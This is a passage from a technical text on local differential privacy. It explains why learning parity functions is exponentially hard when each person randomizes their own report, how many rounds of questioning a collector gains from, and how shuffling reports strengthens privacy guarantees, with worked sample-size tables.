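The theorem is useful for proving impossibility but of little use for estimating how many queries or people a task requires. Feldman and Ghazi (2017), in *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries*, note that the polynomial factors matter in applications. Imitating a protocol with 10,000 reports at ε = 1 and β = 0.05 takes about 27,000 queries with a tolerance of 0.0000002. Turning those queries back into randomized reports, with a new group of people for each query, would take about 7 × 10^19 people, compared with 10,000 in the original protocol.

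The theorem's bound is also on the number of reports, not people. These are equal if everyone reports once, but a collector can request far more reports than there are people by returning to the same people repeatedly and using a small part of ε each time. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that for some tasks such a collector needs exponentially fewer people than one who asks each person once, but leaves open whether this helps with the hard task described next.

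### A rule that leaves no trace in averages

A parity function predicts that an outcome occurs when an odd number of the yes/no facts in a particular subset are true. Suppose the health department has three facts about each patient, each true of half the patients and independent of the others. A reaction to a medicine occurs when exactly one of facts 1 and 3 is true. The department knows that the rule is a parity function but not which of the eight possible subsets it uses. One of the eight is the empty subset, under which nobody has the reaction.

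The department might start by asking what share of patients have fact 1 and had the reaction. The answer is 25% for six of the eight subsets, 50% for {1}, and 0% for the empty subset, so an answer of 25% rules out only the last two. If the question also requires fact 2, the answer is 12.5% unless the hidden subset lies entirely within {1, 2}. The rule with three conditions in the previous section was easy to find because each condition affected an average of its own. Here, the hidden subset affects a query's answer only if the query involves every fact in that subset.

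A partly correct guess doesn't help either. Suppose the department guesses {2, 3}.

| Facts 1, 2, 3 | Reaction, true subset {1, 3} | Prediction, guess {2, 3} | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0 0 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 1 0 | no | yes | no |
| 0 1 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 0 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1 0 1 | no | yes | no |
| 1 1 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 1 1 | no | no | yes |

The guess is right for half the patients, the same as tossing a coin, even though it includes one of the two correct facts. Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of the possible records, however much they overlap. A collector therefore can't start from a rough guess and improve it by swapping one fact at a time.

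More elaborate queries have the same problem. The answer to any query is the sum of a part that does not depend on the outcome and a correlation between the true parity and some function with values between −1 and 1. Different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions, so the squares of the function's correlations with the parities of all 2^d subsets of d facts add up to at most 1. Therefore at most 1/τ² subsets can shift the answer by τ or more. For all the others, the collector may receive the same uninformative answer. At τ = 0.01, a query can rule out at most 10,000 of the roughly 10^18 subsets of 60 facts.

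Learning parity takes roughly 2^d · τ² queries, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. Here d is the number of facts in each record and τ is the tolerance of each query. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use a 1994 bound by Blum, Furst and others, under which no learner succeeds with at most 2^(d/3) queries of tolerance at least 2^(−d/3). The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time, the records are uniformly random, and a small probability of failure is acceptable. With 60 facts, a million queries accurate to one part in a million are not enough.

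### Counting the people

Using the simulation to convert this bound into a number of people gives a weak result. For 60 facts at ε = 1/2 and β = 0.05, it rules out only protocols with fewer than about 6,400 reports. The two-city argument used earlier for a single average gives a much stronger bound here. In one city the outcomes follow a hidden parity, and in the other they are coin tosses. Anyone who could learn the parity could tell the cities apart by checking the learned rule on a few more people.

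For any report w, a change in the outcome alone can change its probability by at most (e^ε − 1) · r(w), where r(w) is the smallest probability of w under any record. This change is the only clue to the parity, and its correlations with the 2^d parities have to share a fixed total, as before. Averaged over all hidden subsets, one report then contributes a KL divergence of at most

(e^ε − 1)²/(4 · 2^d).

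Telling the cities apart with an average error of 25% or less therefore takes at least 2 · 2^d/(e^ε − 1)² people if each reports once. This holds even if the collector sees earlier reports before choosing each question. With 60 facts at ε = 1/2, the minimum is about 5.5 × 10^18 people, more than 600 million times the population of the world. With ten facts, the minimum is only about 4,900. The task is then feasible with about 1.5 million people if the collector asks a fresh group about each of the 1,024 subsets ("does your outcome match this parity?").

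### How a trusted collector learns parity

Without privacy, parity is one of the easiest rules to learn, because each record gives an equation about the hidden subset. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ each be 1 if the corresponding fact belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. If a patient with facts 1 and 2 had the reaction, r₁ + r₂ is odd. If a patient with facts 2 and 3 had it, r₂ + r₃ is odd. If a patient with all three facts didn't have it, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ is even. The first and third equations make r₃ equal to 1, so r₂ is 0 and r₁ is 1. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves such systems quickly for any d.

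It does so by combining whole records, which averaging a function of one record at a time cannot do. Feldman and Ghazi call it the best-known example of a method that needs queries on several records at once. They also consider a version of the local model in which each randomizer acts on the records of a group of k people. For every k, they found a class of rules that is exponentially harder to learn with groups of k than with groups of k + 1.

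Publishing the solution would not be private, because a single record can decide which subset comes out. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues made the method ε-differentially private for a trusted collector, for ε up to 1/2:

1. Toss a fair coin. On heads, announce "no answer" and stop.
2. Pick each record independently with probability ε/4.
3. Solve the equations from the picked records by Gaussian elimination.
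4. Choose one of the solutions at random and publish it. If the equations have no solution, announce "no answer".

A person's record affects the result only if the collector picks it, which happens with probability p = ε/4. If the collector picks it and its equation is consistent with the others, the equation either leaves the set of solutions unchanged or halves it, so the probability of each remaining solution at most doubles. One record can therefore raise the probability of publishing any given subset by a factor of at most 1 + 2p/(1 − p), which is below e^ε.

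A patient's record is more dangerous if it contradicts everybody else's. The equations then have no solution, and refusing to answer would expose that patient if the collector never refused otherwise. The collector therefore refuses half the time regardless of the data. The probability of a refusal is then always at least 1/2, so one record can at most double it. Merely running an ordinary learner on a random subset of the records is not private in general.

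A single run succeeds at least a quarter of the time if n is at least 8(d ln 2 + ln 4)/(εα). For 60 facts, ε = 1/2 and an error of α = 10%, that is about 6,900 people. To succeed more reliably, the collector repeats the run on fresh groups, tests each resulting rule on another group, adds Laplace noise to the measured error rates, and publishes the rule with the lowest one. The total is of order

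d · log(1/β)/(εα),

where β is the probability of failure. Without privacy, (d + log(1/β))/α is enough. By the constants in the proof, a 95% chance of success with 60 facts takes 15 groups of about 34,000 people and 10,000 more for the test, or about 530,000 in all. The proof is generous with people, but even so the total is that of a large survey and not a multiple of humanity.

### Learning from any finite list of rules

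A trusted collector can do something similar for almost any rule, given enough computing time. Let H be a finite list of candidate rules, and let m(h) be the number of people in the data whose outcome rule h gets wrong. The collector publishes a rule at random, choosing each h with probability proportional to

e^(−ε·m(h)/2).

Replacing one person's record changes every m(h) by at most 1. The weight of a rule changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights, which gives ε-differential privacy. A rule that makes 100 more mistakes than the best one is e^(−50ε) times as likely to come out. There may be a great many bad rules, but their number adds only ln|H| to the exponent that the collector has to beat. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that

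n = 6(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²}

people are enough to find a rule whose error is within α of the best on the list, with probability 1 − β. The rules don't have to fit the data perfectly. When ε is at least α, the first term in the maximum is the smaller one, and privacy does not increase the order of the sample size at all.

This covers most of what anyone could learn without privacy. If a learner's output fits into a polynomial number of bits, the list of possible outputs is at most exponentially long, so the logarithm of its length is polynomial. The drawback is computing time, because the collector has to score every rule on the list. For the 2^60 parities on 60 facts, that is about 10^18 scores, and each additional fact doubles the number.

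| Facts d | Raw records, no privacy | Trusted collector, Gaussian elimination | Trusted collector, scoring every subset | Local model, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 110,000 | 6,000 | 4,900 |
| 20 | 170 | 190,000 | 10,100 | 5 million |
| 30 | 240 | 280,000 | 14,300 | 5.1 billion |
| 60 | 450 | 530,000 | 26,800 | 5.5 × 10^18 |

*People needed to learn a parity function with ε = 1/2, α = 10% and β = 5%. The first three columns of people give numbers that are enough. The last gives a minimum for any local method in which each person reports once.*

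The central columns grow in proportion to d, while the local column doubles with each additional fact. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020) describes the parity result as the first exponential separation between the central and local models, and also proves a lower bound for shuffled reports. No general theorem about differential privacy could imply this separation, because the central and local algorithms satisfy the same inequality with the same ε.

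### Privacy is different from tolerance of noise

Parity shows that private learning and learning from faulty data are different problems. They can seem the same because a method for either must not depend too much on any one record, and because statistical queries work for both.

Gaussian elimination fails when some outcomes in the data are wrong. If 10% of outcomes are wrong, the chance that 60 records are all correct is 0.18%, and if 25% are wrong it is about one in 30 million. The chance falls exponentially with d. Reyzin (2020) reports in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that the fastest known method for *learning parity with noise*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes 2^(O(d/log d)) time, and that researchers widely believe no efficient method exists. Some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption. Yet the trusted collector learns parity privately in polynomial time.

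The collector can do so because the learned rule has to be accurate only when the data follow a parity, whereas the privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset. On faulty data, the private learner may output "no answer", and it almost always would. It solves about 4,300 equations together in each of the 15 groups above, so if just 1% of outcomes were wrong, some equation in each group would almost certainly contradict the others.

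In the local model, noise is unavoidable because people add it themselves. Suppose they revealed their 60 facts and randomized only the outcome, at ε = 1/2. About 38% of the outcomes would be wrong, and the collector would face the problem of learning parity with noise. Data from about 6,000 people would be enough to identify the subset, but the collector would have to search through the candidates to find it. When people randomize the whole record, that information is lost, and no amount of computing can recover it. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that local learning is therefore strictly weaker than learning with wrong labels.

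Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, found that privacy in the central model does make a method tolerate faulty data, but only if the method almost never fails. Altering m records can multiply the failure probability of an ε-private method by at most e^(εm). A method that fails with a tiny probability β therefore still works after someone corrupts about log(1/β)/ε records.

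The parity learner narrowly avoids this. Its sample size contains the product d log(1/β), so the share of corrupted records that it must tolerate never exceeds about α/d, or 0.17% for 60 facts. The method that scores every subset needs only d + log(1/β) in place of the product, and for very small β it tolerates a share of the order of α. A fast private learner with a sample size of order log(1/β)/(εα) for very small β would have to do the same, and Georgiev and Hopkins show that it would solve an NP-hard problem. If RP ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, some of the increase in sample size that the fast learner needs is unavoidable.

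Other kinds of stability also allow parity. A learner is *replicable* if it usually produces exactly the same rule when rerun on fresh data with the same random bits. Until 2026, every efficient replicable method that worked for arbitrary distributions of records had a version that used statistical queries. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gave the first method without such a version, and that method learns parity. Parity is hard in the local model because no single step can combine two people's true records, a restriction that neither central privacy nor replicability imposes.

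### How much parity matters in practice

One view is that collectors lose almost nothing, since most standard learning methods need only statistical queries. Reyzin adds support vector machines, principal component analysis and the usual methods for neural networks to the methods in the previous section, some in slightly modified form. The few known exceptions are mainly variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. Analysts don't use Gaussian elimination on parities to study medical records, and real outcomes seldom follow an exact rule. When a substantial share of outcomes are wrong, nobody knows a fast method for learning long parities even from raw data, so local privacy prevents something that collectors couldn't do anyway.

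The opposite view starts from the fact that some ordinary kinds of rules can compute small parities. A *decision tree* predicts by asking a series of yes/no questions, each depending on the last answer. Reyzin shows that a tree with seven questions can compute the parity of three facts, and a tree with 63 can do so for six. A collector who wants to be able to learn any tree of that size must therefore be able to learn those parities. The same is true of rules in *disjunctive normal form*, which predict the outcome if any one of several combinations of conditions holds.

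Reyzin extends the result to such classes using the *statistical query dimension*, the largest number N of rules in a class such that any two have correlation at most 1/N. Learning the class with tolerance τ takes at least (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries. Parities on d facts have N = 2^d, although their VC dimension, which determines how many raw records a learner needs, is only d. For decision trees and disjunctive normal forms, N grows faster than any polynomial in their size.

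No one knows an efficient way to learn decision trees or disjunctive normal forms, even from raw records. But the local model also increases the number of people needed, which can matter even when the computation is easy, for example when a reaction depends on the parity of a few facts out of 60.

| Facts in the hidden subset | Possible subsets | Raw records, no privacy | Local model, at least | Local model, one group per subset |
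|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,770 | 105 | 8,400 | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 34,220 | 134 | 160,000 | 64 million |
| 6 | 50 million | 207 | 240 million | 140 billion |

*ε = 1/2, α = 10%, β = 5%.*

A researcher with raw data could find a six-fact parity from 207 records, because an ordinary computer can quickly check 50 million subsets against them. A collector in the local model would need data from at least 240 million people to find the same parity. A large company could do the local search for a two-fact parity, but most health departments could not.

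The number of people needed depends on whether parts of the pattern show up separately. If people with kidney disease have the reaction somewhat more often than others, a query about kidney disease alone reveals this, and the collector can build up the rule from there. Most successful predictive models probably rely on such partial effects, which is a good reason not to treat parity as typical. The risk of missing a pattern is greatest when its individual parts have no effect, and a local survey that finds no such pattern is weak evidence that none exists.

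The local model also limits which future methods collectors can use. Reyzin concludes that learning decision trees and similar classes efficiently seems to require fundamentally different methods from today's. If someone invents one that works by combining raw records, a trusted collector might be able to make it private, as happened with Gaussian elimination, but a collector who holds only randomized reports could not use it.

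## How many rounds of questions to allow

A collector who asks each person once can't learn a long parity function, even by using early reports to decide what to ask next. Using early reports this way does let the collector learn some easier rules from a feasible number of people, while a collector who has to write every question in advance would need exponentially many.

Joseph, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy*, distinguish three settings:

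- In a *noninteractive* protocol, the collector fixes everybody's randomizer before seeing any report.
- In a *sequentially interactive* protocol, the collector can choose a person's randomizer after seeing other people's reports, but asks each person only once.
- In a *fully interactive* protocol, the collector can also return to people who have already reported, as long as everything they send stays within ε in total.

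A *round* consists of all the people whose questions depend on the same earlier reports, so they can answer at once. A sequential protocol can have from two rounds to as many rounds as there are people, and a fully interactive one can have more. Sending one person a fixed list of questions doesn't count as interaction, because the list amounts to a single randomizer.

### What a round costs

In a single round, all devices can report in parallel. With several rounds, the collector has to wait for slow devices each time, and a device that answered once may be offline when the collector returns. Dagan and Feldman (2021) note in *Interaction Is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints* that the systems used in industry, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft, are noninteractive.

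The waiting adds up when the collector fits a model. Private gradient descent with one person per step would take a million rounds for a million people. Sending the same weights to a whole batch of people reduces this, but the collector still needs one round per step. The perceptron needs on the order of 1/γ² rounds, where γ is the *margin*, the smallest distance between any record and the boundary between the two predictions when every record has length 1. At a margin of 0.05 that is about 400 rounds, which would take more than a year at one round a day, and people's behavior may change in that time.

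Follow-up questions also make privacy harder to get right. *Locally Private Subgraph Counting via Noisy Adjacency Matrix* (2025) studies how to count patterns in a social network when each person holds only their own list of contacts. In the second round, each person computes a number from their true list and the noisy network from the first round. The noise added to this number has to hide the effect of any one contact, but that effect depends on the random first-round reports. Without enough noise, an attacker can try possible contact lists until one produces the reported number. Duchi and Rogers add that in a general fully interactive protocol, one person's privacy may depend on how other participants behave, and some of them may be dishonest.

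### A rule that takes two rounds

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues gave the first example of a rule that is far harder to learn in one round than in several. In *masked parity*, each record contains d yes/no facts, a number i from 1 to d, a switch and an outcome. The rule has a hidden string r of d bits and a hidden bit a. If a person's switch is on, the outcome is bit i of r. If it is off, the outcome is the parity of the facts that r selects, reversed if a is 1. Everything except the outcome is uniformly random, so half the people have the switch on.

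With 60 facts and ε = 1/2, a collector can learn the rule in two rounds:

1. About 4.5 million people send a randomized row of 120 bits by unary encoding, with one position for each combination of i and outcome. People whose switch is off start from a blank row. The reports show all 60 bits of r with a probability of about 95%.
2. The collector sends r to about 600 new people. Those whose switch is off say by randomized response whether their outcome matches the parity that r selects, and the others toss a coin. The majority shows a.

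With one round, the collector must write the second question before knowing r. There are 2^60 versions of it, and only the one with the right r is useful. The two-city argument for plain parity also applies here, with a = 0 in one city and a = 1 in the other, and gives the same minimum of about 5.5 × 10^18 people. This holds even if the collector learns r after all the reports are in. A one-round collector can still predict the outcome for people whose switch is on, but must guess for the rest, so it is wrong about a quarter of the time.

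Daniely and Feldman call this class of rules highly unnatural, because half of the records provide the key to the other half. The example also depends on the population, since even an interactive collector couldn't find the key if nobody's switch were on. Masked parity therefore proves that interaction can matter, but not that it matters for any rule a collector would want to learn.

### Ordinary rules that need follow-up questions

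Daniely and Feldman found two natural kinds of rule that can take far fewer people to learn when the collector can ask questions over several rounds. A *linear separator* adds up weights for a person's facts and predicts the outcome if the total exceeds a threshold. A *decision list* checks conditions in order and uses the prediction attached to the first one that applies. For example, it might predict a reaction if the patient is over 60, otherwise predict none if the patient takes the medicine with food, and so on. For both kinds of rule, an interactive collector needs a number of people polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/α, with one question per person. A one-round collector who doesn't know how the facts are distributed needs a number exponential in d for linear separators and in the cube root of d for decision lists, even if the learned rule only has to be slightly better than guessing.

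Their proof uses *margin complexity*, which measures how narrowly the rules in a class separate records. Suppose we represent every possible record by a point at a distance of at most 1 from the origin, in a space with any number of dimensions. We use the same points for all the rules, and for each rule a flat boundary through the origin separates the records that get one prediction from those that get the other. If we can keep every point at least 1/M from every boundary, the margin complexity of the class is at most M.

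Decision lists show how M can become large. We can turn a list of ten conditions into a weighted vote by giving the conditions weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, so that each condition outweighs all the later ones combined. The last condition then decides some cases with one vote out of 1,023. For long lists, no other representation avoids very small margins.

The argument has four steps.

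1. The simulation described in the previous section turns a one-round protocol into a fixed list of m statistical queries.
2. As with parity, the outcome affects the answer to each query only through its correlation with some function of the rest of the record. The protocol therefore commits the collector in advance to at most m such functions.
3. Suppose that, for some rule f and some population, none of these functions has a correlation of 1/m or more with f. The collector may then receive answers that ignore the outcome, and would receive the same answers if the true rule were the exact opposite of f. Nothing it learns from them can beat guessing in both cases.
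4. So for every rule and every population, at least one of the functions must correlate with the rule. Earlier work had shown that such a short list can exist only if the margin complexity is at most of order m^(3/2).

A one-round collector therefore needs at least on the order of M^(2/3)/e^ε people. The proof requires the class to contain the opposite of each of its rules. An interactive collector avoids the problem in step 3 by choosing later functions based on earlier answers.

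Daniely and Feldman also found a partial remedy for classes with a small margin complexity, in which only questions that leave out the outcome have to wait for earlier answers. Let s be a person's score under the current weights, and y the person's outcome, coded as +1 or −1. Apart from some small shifts that rule out a solution with all weights at zero, their loss for this person is

|s| − y·s,

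which is zero if the score has the right sign and 2|s| if it doesn't. The first term doesn't involve the outcome. The second does, but it changes with the weights at a rate that depends only on the person's record and not on the weights themselves. The collector can therefore ask about the second term once, in advance, and ask only about the first term in later rounds.

If the collector already knows how the characteristics are distributed, or has public records without outcomes, it can calculate the first term itself, and the whole method takes one round. The method proves that this is possible, but it isn't practical as it stands. For ten characteristics, a margin of 0.1 and an error of 10%, the bounds are of the order of 10^10 queries with tolerances of the order of 10^−9.

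### What a collector can learn in one round

A small margin complexity doesn't guarantee that a collector can learn a rule in one round. Daniely and Feldman suspected this, and Dagan and Feldman proved it. Even if the two groups are a distance γ apart, a one-round collector needs a number of people exponential in a power of 1/γ or of d, while an interactive collector needs only a polynomial number. The same is true of minimizing a general convex loss, which is what gradient descent does.

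These results describe growth rates and give little information about small models. For convex losses, the exponent in the lower bound is a constant times the smaller of d^0.16 and (1/α)^0.19, and d^0.16 is only about 3 for 1,000 weights. Some models are also much easier to fit in one round. Least-squares regression needs only the averages of products of pairs of measurements, and the collector can list these products in advance. With ten characteristics, there are 65 products. Principal component analysis works in a similar way. A one-round method for logistic regression needs a number of people that grows faster than any polynomial in 1/α but much more slowly than an exponential.

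The answer is nearly complete for *agnostic* learning, where no rule has to fit the data perfectly. *Learning versus Refutation in Noninteractive Local Differential Privacy* (Edmonds, Nikolov and Pitassi, 2022) starts from a matrix W with a row for each rule and a column for each possible record without its outcome. Each entry is the rule's prediction for that record, +1 or −1. Suppose W is the product of two matrices, R and A. Each person can multiply their column of A by their outcome and send a randomized version of the result. The collector averages the reports and multiplies the average by R to estimate how well every rule fits. The noise is proportional to the length of the longest column of A, and multiplying by R can magnify it by up to the length of R's longest row.

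The smallest possible product of these two lengths is the *γ₂ norm* of W. In the approximate version, g, each entry of W may be off by up to α. A sample of order

g² · log(|C|/β)/(ε²α²)

is enough, where |C| is the number of rules and β the probability of failure. Edmonds and colleagues prove that the factor g²/(ε²α²) is unavoidable, up to a slight change in the accuracy.

This fits two results from earlier sections. If the rules are "the person is in age band j", g is at most 3 however many bands there are, so the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of bands. For parities on d facts, g is of order 2^(d/2), so g squared is of order 2^d, which matches the parity bound.

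A one-round collector can find a conjunction that fits the data exactly, if one exists, with a polynomial number of people. When no conjunction fits exactly, finding the best one in a single round takes exponentially many. This is a limitation for a health department, whose data will rarely fit any rule exactly. No one has yet found a similar formula for rules that fit exactly.

### Going back to the same people

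Asking the same people again usually gains little. Joseph and colleagues consider protocols in which the ε values of each person's separate reports add up to at most k times the ε of the whole protocol. They prove that the collector can replace any such protocol with one that asks each person once but needs about k times as many people. For nearly all published protocols k is 1, because their privacy proofs add up the separate values. In those protocols, asking people again reduces the number needed by at most a constant factor.

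The sum of the rounds' ε values can exceed the true total if a person's true answers restrict each other. Suppose each person holds one of d values, and the collector asks everyone about one value per round. Those who hold that value answer by randomized response at ε, and everybody else tosses a fair coin. This resembles unary encoding with the bits sent one at a time, and the whole protocol satisfies ε for the same reason, although the rounds' ε values add up to about dε/2.

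*Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* uses this effect to build a task that takes far fewer people if the collector can question them repeatedly. The collector has to find a path down a tree from the root to a suitable leaf. Half the people know which branch to take at each point in one hidden layer of the tree, and the other half know the same for another hidden layer. At each point, the collector asks everybody whether each branch is the one their layer specifies. Almost every true answer is "no". Each person has at most one "yes" to hide overall, so randomizing each answer with privacy parameter ε/2 keeps the total privacy loss within ε, however many questions there are. The collector needs on the order of K/ε² people, where K sets the size of the tree. If it may ask each person only once, it needs at least on the order of 2^K/ε² people.

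Nobody could run this protocol, because even at K = 1 the number of layers would have about 10^79 digits, and everybody would have to answer questions about every layer. Any protocol that needs exponentially fewer people must collect exponentially many reports from each person.

The equivalence with statistical queries limits the number of reports, not the number of people, so it doesn't show how many people a fully interactive collector needs to learn parity. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* conjectures that this number is still exponential in d but doesn't prove it, and the question still seems to be open. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) derives an exponential bound for parity under local privacy in a new way, but presents it as a recovery of the result by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues.

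The number of rounds allowed makes little difference to collectors. Taking t reports from each person can reduce the number of people needed by at most a factor of order t. To learn a parity on 60 facts at ε = 1/2 from the whole world's population, the collector would need on the order of 700 million reports from each person. If privacy is proved by adding up the values of ε, learning parity is exponentially hard however many rounds the collector uses.

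### Where extra rounds gain little or nothing

For many common tasks, one round is as good as any number, up to a constant factor. For estimating the averages of d separate facts, a one-round method reaches the limit that Duchi and Rogers proved for any form of interaction. Joseph and colleagues proved that a simple one-round test for deciding which of two known populations the reports came from is optimal even among fully interactive tests. According to *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints* (2020), interaction also doesn't help with learning or testing a whole distribution when error is measured in total variation.

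*Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) protects all of a person's links in a network together, and shows that its limits on counting links also apply to protocols with several rounds. *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a one-round algorithm for convex losses when only the outcome is private, so a collector may be able to avoid the many rounds of private gradient descent if the characteristics are not sensitive.

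A few rounds can bring moderate gains when early reports narrow down what to ask next. One example is choosing which of k candidate distributions best matches a population. In one round, the number of people has to grow as k·log k, because all k candidates need accurate estimates at once. *Sample-Optimal Locally Private Hypothesis Selection and the Provable Benefits of Interactivity* (2023) reduces this number to order k with follow-up questions. *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection* (2020) had already come within logarithmic factors of order k using on the order of log log k rounds, or about four for a million candidates, ignoring constants. *The Role of Interactivity in Structured Estimation* (2022) points out that this task is a form of estimating d averages when only one differs from zero, a problem where Duchi and colleagues had suspected that interaction might help.

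Two rounds can also make a collector's question much simpler. Suppose the collector wants the average height of a density curve at people's own values, which is the integral of the curve's square. It can estimate the curve from a first group, then ask a second group how high the estimated curve is at their values. *Interactive versus non-interactive locally differentially private estimation* (2020) proves that, for rougher densities, interaction makes the error in this quantity shrink faster as the number of people grows. Ghazi and colleagues found that interaction also helps with some statistics on pairs of people, such as one that assigns a random score of +1 or −1 to each pair of possible values.

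Similarly, in a runoff election, the useful second question is which of the two finalists a voter prefers, and nobody knows the finalists before the first round. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) finds that asking in rounds lowers the noise in runoffs and some other voting systems, so a smaller winning margin is enough to identify the winner.

The gain is larger when a few important characteristics are hidden among many. *On the Limits of Sparse Linear Model with Shuffled Differential Privacy* (2026) studies a linear model in which only k of d weights are nonzero. It uses a weaker trust model, in which an intermediary shuffles the reports before the collector sees them. With one round, the error due to privacy grows with √d, however many records each person holds. With two rounds, it grows with √k instead. For 10 nonzero weights among 10,000, these terms differ by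 a factor of about 32.

| Task | People needed in one round | People needed with follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell two known populations apart | 1/(ε²Δ²) | Same order |
| Estimate d separate averages | d²/(ε²α²) | Same order |
| Pick the best of k distributions | k·log k | k |
| Learn a linear separator on d facts | Exponential in d | Polynomial in d |
| Learn masked parity, 60 facts, ε = 1/2 | At least 5.5 × 10^18 | About 4.5 million |

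*Each person answers once. Δ is the total variation distance between the two populations, and α² is the total squared error of the averages. The first two rows are for ε up to 1. The k rows omit the dependence on ε and the accuracy.*

### Choosing the number of rounds

If the collector can write every question in full before anyone reports, it should use one round. This is possible for shares, averages, least-squares regression and conjunctions that fit exactly.

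Two rounds are usually worth the wait if a first group's answers could supply something the second question needs, such as the range that contains an average, a shortlist of characteristics, or the names of two finalists. The collector should divide people into two groups and ask each person once, using the whole of ε. The method in an earlier section that locates a person-level average before measuring it works this way.

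Some methods need many rounds because each question depends on earlier answers, as in gradient descent, where each question uses the current weights. Before accepting many rounds, the collector should check whether only the outcome needs protection, whether public records can supply the characteristics, and whether least squares would be good enough. If none of these helps, the number of rounds depends on the time available. A collector with a million people and 100 days could run one round a day with 10,000 people in each. This may give a worse model than more rounds would, but no one has ruled out good methods with few rounds. Daniely and Feldman's bounds for linear separators don't exclude even a two-round method, and Dagan and Feldman also left the question open.

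Questioning the same people again makes sense mainly when the collector can't find enough new ones. The collector should then split each person's ε across the planned reports and expect accuracy at most a constant factor better than one well-chosen question per person would give.

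## Choosing between local privacy and its alternatives

If a collector has chosen a good randomizer and a sensible number of rounds but still has too few people for accurate results, the remaining way to improve accuracy is to ask people for some trust. They could trust the collector completely, as in the central model, or they could trust an intermediary, a cryptographic protocol, or a collector who sees raw data from only a few volunteers.

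Cheu and Ullman (2020), in *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation*, rank four trust models by how much a collector can learn under each. The collector can learn the least in the local model and the most in the central model. The other two models fall in between. In the *shuffle model*, the collector sees every report but not who sent it. In the *pan-private model*, the collector handles raw data as it arrives but stores only a private summary, so a thief who breaks in once learns little about anyone.

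### Mixing the reports

In the shuffle model, people randomize their data on their own devices and send the reports to a shuffler, which removes names and other identifiers and passes the reports to the collector in random order. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reports are encrypted so that the collector can read them but the shuffler cannot. The shuffler and the collector would then have to cooperate to link a person to an answer.

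Mixing strengthens the guarantee because other people's noise hides each person's report. Suppose a million people answer the drug question by randomized response at ε = 1. Each report is wrong 27% of the time, as if 54% of people reported a fair coin toss and the rest told the truth. About 538,000 reports are then coin tosses, and the number of "yes" reports among them has a standard deviation of about 367. One person's answer changes the total by at most 1, so a collector who sees only the mixed reports learns almost nothing about that answer.

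Feldman and colleagues extend this argument to every local randomizer. Let ε₀ be the privacy parameter of each person's own report. The local inequality implies that any person's report is at least e^−ε₀ times as likely as the same report from somebody with different data. So with probability e^−ε₀, we can treat another person's report as a "clone", which imitates either the man's true data or some alternative, depending on a fair coin toss. With a million people at ε₀ = 1, there are about 368,000 clones, and the man's own report is lost among them. Feldman and colleagues prove that the mixed reports are differentially private with

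ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)),

as long as ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). For n = 1,000,000, ε₀ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, this gives ε ≈ 0.023.

The small failure probability δ is essential here, although it brings no benefit in the local model. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* reports Balcer and Cheu's proof that if δ is zero and everyone sends one message, the mixed reports are no more private than the separate ones. If a million people all reported "yes", the reports would reveal as much about each sender after mixing as before, and only δ lets us ignore such an unlikely event.

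A collector can keep ε₀ at 1, which leaves the accuracy unchanged and makes the mixed reports very private, or raise ε₀ and use the mixing to make up for the weaker local privacy. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) quotes a tighter formula that shows how far ε₀ can be raised this way.

| ε₀ of each report | ε after mixing | Typical noise in the count of users | 1% belief can rise to, if someone links reports to people |
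|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 960 people | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.048 | 425 people | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 138 people | 36% |
| 8.7 | 1.0 | 13 people | 98% |

*Randomized response with a million people and δ = 0.000001.*

At ε₀ = 8.7, only about one person in 6,000 gives a wrong answer, so privacy depends almost entirely on the shuffler. It also depends on how many participants are honest. If an attacker controls 900,000 of the million accounts, only the other 100,000 people's reports help hide any one person's answer. The shuffled reports would still have an ε of about 0.06 at ε₀ = 1, but at ε₀ = 8.7 the formula no longer guarantees any improvement from shuffling.

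For a simple count, even the noise of 13 people is more than necessary. *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) derives the smallest possible error in the count when each person sends one message. This error stays bounded as the number of people n grows, so the error in the estimated share falls as 1/n, as it does with a trusted collector. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the lower limit on the count's error is about 6 people.

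For lists of numbers, such as gradients, the randomizer that is best in the local model may not be best after shuffling. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) presents a randomizer designed for shuffling. When n is large and the target ε is very small, its guarantee approaches that of a trusted collector who adds the same amount of Gaussian noise.

### What mixing doesn't make easy

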